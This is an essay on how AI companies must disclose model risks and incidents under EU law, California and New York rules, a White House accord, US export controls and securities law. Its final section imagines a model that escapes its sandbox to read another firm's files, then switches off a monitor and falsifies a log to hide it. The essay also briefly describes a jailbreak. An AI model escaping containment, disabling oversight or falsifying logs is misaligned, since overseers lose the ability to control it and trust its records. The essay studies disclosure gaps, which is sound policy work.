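
### The EU's Code of Practice

The European Union's AI Act imposes duties on companies that offer general-purpose AI models in the EU. A Code of Practice, published in July 2025, explains how companies can meet these duties. Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined, but the Act also applies to companies that don't sign. The duties began in August 2025, and the Act set August 2026 as the date from which the European Commission could fine companies for breaking them.

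Companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI must send the EU's AI Office a report before they put one of the most powerful models on the market. The report describes the model, the tests and the safeguards, and explains why the company considers the remaining risk acceptable. The company must publish a summary only if this is necessary to assess or reduce the risk, and it can remove sensitive commercial information from the summary.

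The AI Office therefore sees much more than California's Office of Emergency Services does. Bowen and colleagues noted that the Code's second draft required companies to compare a model's risk with and without safeguards. They also noted that Article 92 of the Act lets the authorities evaluate models themselves, using the source code if necessary. This power makes the authorities less dependent on the results a company chooses to share.

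The Code also covers a wider range of incidents, which can include cybersecurity breaches that injure nobody. Companies have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm.

The Act is also weak on models that stay inside a company, because the model report is due when a model goes on the market. Its introductory notes exclude models used for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. It isn't obvious how this exclusion applies to an unreleased model that writes most of the code for a company's products.

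### The White House accord

The US government has mostly relied on voluntary agreements. According to PPC Land, an executive order of 2 June 2026 set up a voluntary review of the most advanced models before release. On 29 September, Trump published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (his administration's name for AI in general). *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists the signatories as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, which is part of SpaceX.

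*US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (Free Press Journal, 2026) reported that the accord asks for technical controls, internal monitoring, independent audits and board oversight, and leaves room for a federal law later. "Morally binding" means a company can break the accord without committing an offence. *Trump, Johnson preview a new AI self-policing pact* (Gold and Talcott, 2026) raised the question of enforcement before the White House had released the text.

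*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that each company in the accord has now agreed to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December 2026. By 31 January 2027, each company should have minimum internal standards for those controls and should aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

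A company could meet the auditing deadline just by signing a contract, since the auditor has no deadline for finishing. None of the deadlines requires the company to publish what the auditor finds. An auditor who reports only to the company can still help its board, but outsiders will learn little beyond the fact that the audit exists.

### The order to suspend Mythos 5 and Fable 5

The US government also has powers that don't depend on a company's consent. Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department on 12 June 2026, three days after releasing Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the letter ordered it to cut off access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic disabled both models for all customers to make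 sure it complied.

The Commerce Department used export controls, which restrict the transfer of sensitive technology to foreigners. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig called this an escalation in the use of such controls and warned that AI companies might need to check their users' nationality.

The letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic understood that somebody had shown the government a jailbreak, meaning a way round Fable's safeguards. According to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*, the researchers who found it were reportedly at Amazon. Anthropic described the method as little more than asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. The method had exposed a few minor, known flaws, which Anthropic said other public models, including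 OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find.

Two weeks later, the Commerce Department let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a small group of organisations working on cyber defence, Fortune (2026) reported. The department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day. In exchange, Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, report malicious activity to the government, and help develop standards for future models. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, as saying his department had evaluated the "diversion risks", the risk of the models reaching the wrong people.

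Anthropic had spent two months publicising Mythos's ability to attack software, and it could not control how the government would react to those claims. By June it had a strong commercial reason to play down what the jailbreak could do. Its statement does not contradict its earlier warnings, since a narrow jailbreak may unlock only a model's simplest skills. But the government did not publish its evidence, so the public heard the details mainly from Anthropic, which wanted the order withdrawn.

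Anthropic did not object to the government having the power to block a release, but it wanted the law to set a process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". That seems right, partly because unpredictable orders could discourage disclosure. A company that expects to lose its best product over a minor jailbreak has less reason to look for jailbreaks or disclose them.

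*US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reported that the government also asked OpenAI that month to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at first.

### Exaggeration and half-truths

Most false claims about what a model can do are unrelated to catastrophic risk, so SB 53 does not cover them. Securities law, which protects investors, and advertising law, which protects customers, can apply instead. Regulators call it "AI washing" when a company exaggerates its use of AI or what its AI can do.

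In March 2024 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) settled cases against two investment advisers. Delphia had claimed to use AI to analyse its clients' data and choose investments, but the SEC found that the firm did not have that ability. Global Predictions had falsely called itself the first regulated AI financial adviser. Delphia paid $225,000 and Global Predictions paid $175,000. In April 2025, prosecutors alleged that the founder of a shopping app, Nate, had raised more than $40 million by claiming that AI completed purchases when people were doing the work.

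Advertising law can also apply to claims a company has not tested. The Federal Trade Commission alleged that DoNotPay, which sold what it called a "robot lawyer", had not checked whether its product worked as well as a human lawyer. DoNotPay agreed in 2024 to pay $193,000.

Announcements by the leading AI companies are a harder problem, because they usually describe real results and mislead, if at all, by leaving things out. In *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024), the US Supreme Court held that under the SEC's main anti-fraud rule, a company is not liable merely for saying nothing, but it can be liable if an omission makes something it did say misleading. The omitted fact also has to be material, meaning that a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. A model's brief escape from a sandbox might not be material, but a fault that forced the company to cancel its next product probably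 would be.

The rules are stricter when a company first offers shares to the public, as Anthropic did in November. The company must file a registration statement that discusses the main risks of the investment, and it can be liable for leaving out a required fact. Companies normally get some legal protection for forecasts with proper warnings, but not for forecasts made in connection with a first public offering.

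### A discovery announced and two incidents left out

Suppose Heron's makers are based in California, earned $2 billion last year, are listed on a US stock exchange and signed the White House accord. They trained Heron with more than 10^26 calculations. Their staff use it every day, but it isn't on sale.

On 1 February 2027 the company announces that Heron has proved a famous theorem, but does not mention two incidents in January, in which nobody was hurt. During a cybersecurity test, Heron escaped from its sandbox and read files on another firm's server. Later, while writing code for staff, it switched off a monitor and put a false entry in the log to hide this.

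The table shows which duties seem to arise from the wording of the laws, though a court might read them differently.

| Information | Who must receive it | When | What remains voluntary |
|---|---|---|---|
| **The proof** | Nobody | No deadline | Announcing it, and giving the cost and the number of failed attempts |
| **The company's safety framework** | The public | Already due, with important changes published within 30 days | How strict to make most of it |
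| **Assessments of catastrophic risk from using Heron internally** | California's Office of Emergency Services, in summary | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule | Telling the public |
| **A transparency report on Heron** | Nobody yet | When the company deploys Heron | Publishing one earlier |
| **The sandbox escape** | Perhaps nobody under SB 53, since it caused no injury | Within 15 days, if it counts as a critical safety incident | Telling the public, and telling the other firm unless another law or a contract requires it |
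| **The disabled monitor** | California, and perhaps New York, if it showed a materially higher catastrophic risk | Within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York | Telling the public |
| **Facts needed to keep a statement to investors from misleading them** | Investors | When the company makes the statement | Mentioning other incidents, unless a filing rule requires it |
| **The outside auditor's findings** | Nobody, under the accord's published deadlines | No deadline | Publishing them |

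The company could comply with all of this while the public learns only about the theorem. The disabled monitor is the incident most likely to need a report, but the company first judges whether it was serious enough. If the company decides it wasn't, a safety team member who disagrees can go to the attorney general with SB 53's protection.

The company's position changes if the announcement adds that Heron "stayed within its limits throughout testing", because that claim is false and could be a misleading statement about how the company manages catastrophic risk. It might also mislead investors. A cautious lawyer would delete the sentence and probably wouldn't suggest replacing it with an account of the two incidents, because saying nothing is legally safer than making either statement.

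If the company puts Heron on sale in March, it will have to publish a transparency report with a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments. SB 53 does not list incidents among the report's required contents, so the company could leave out both incidents unless they had affected the assessments.
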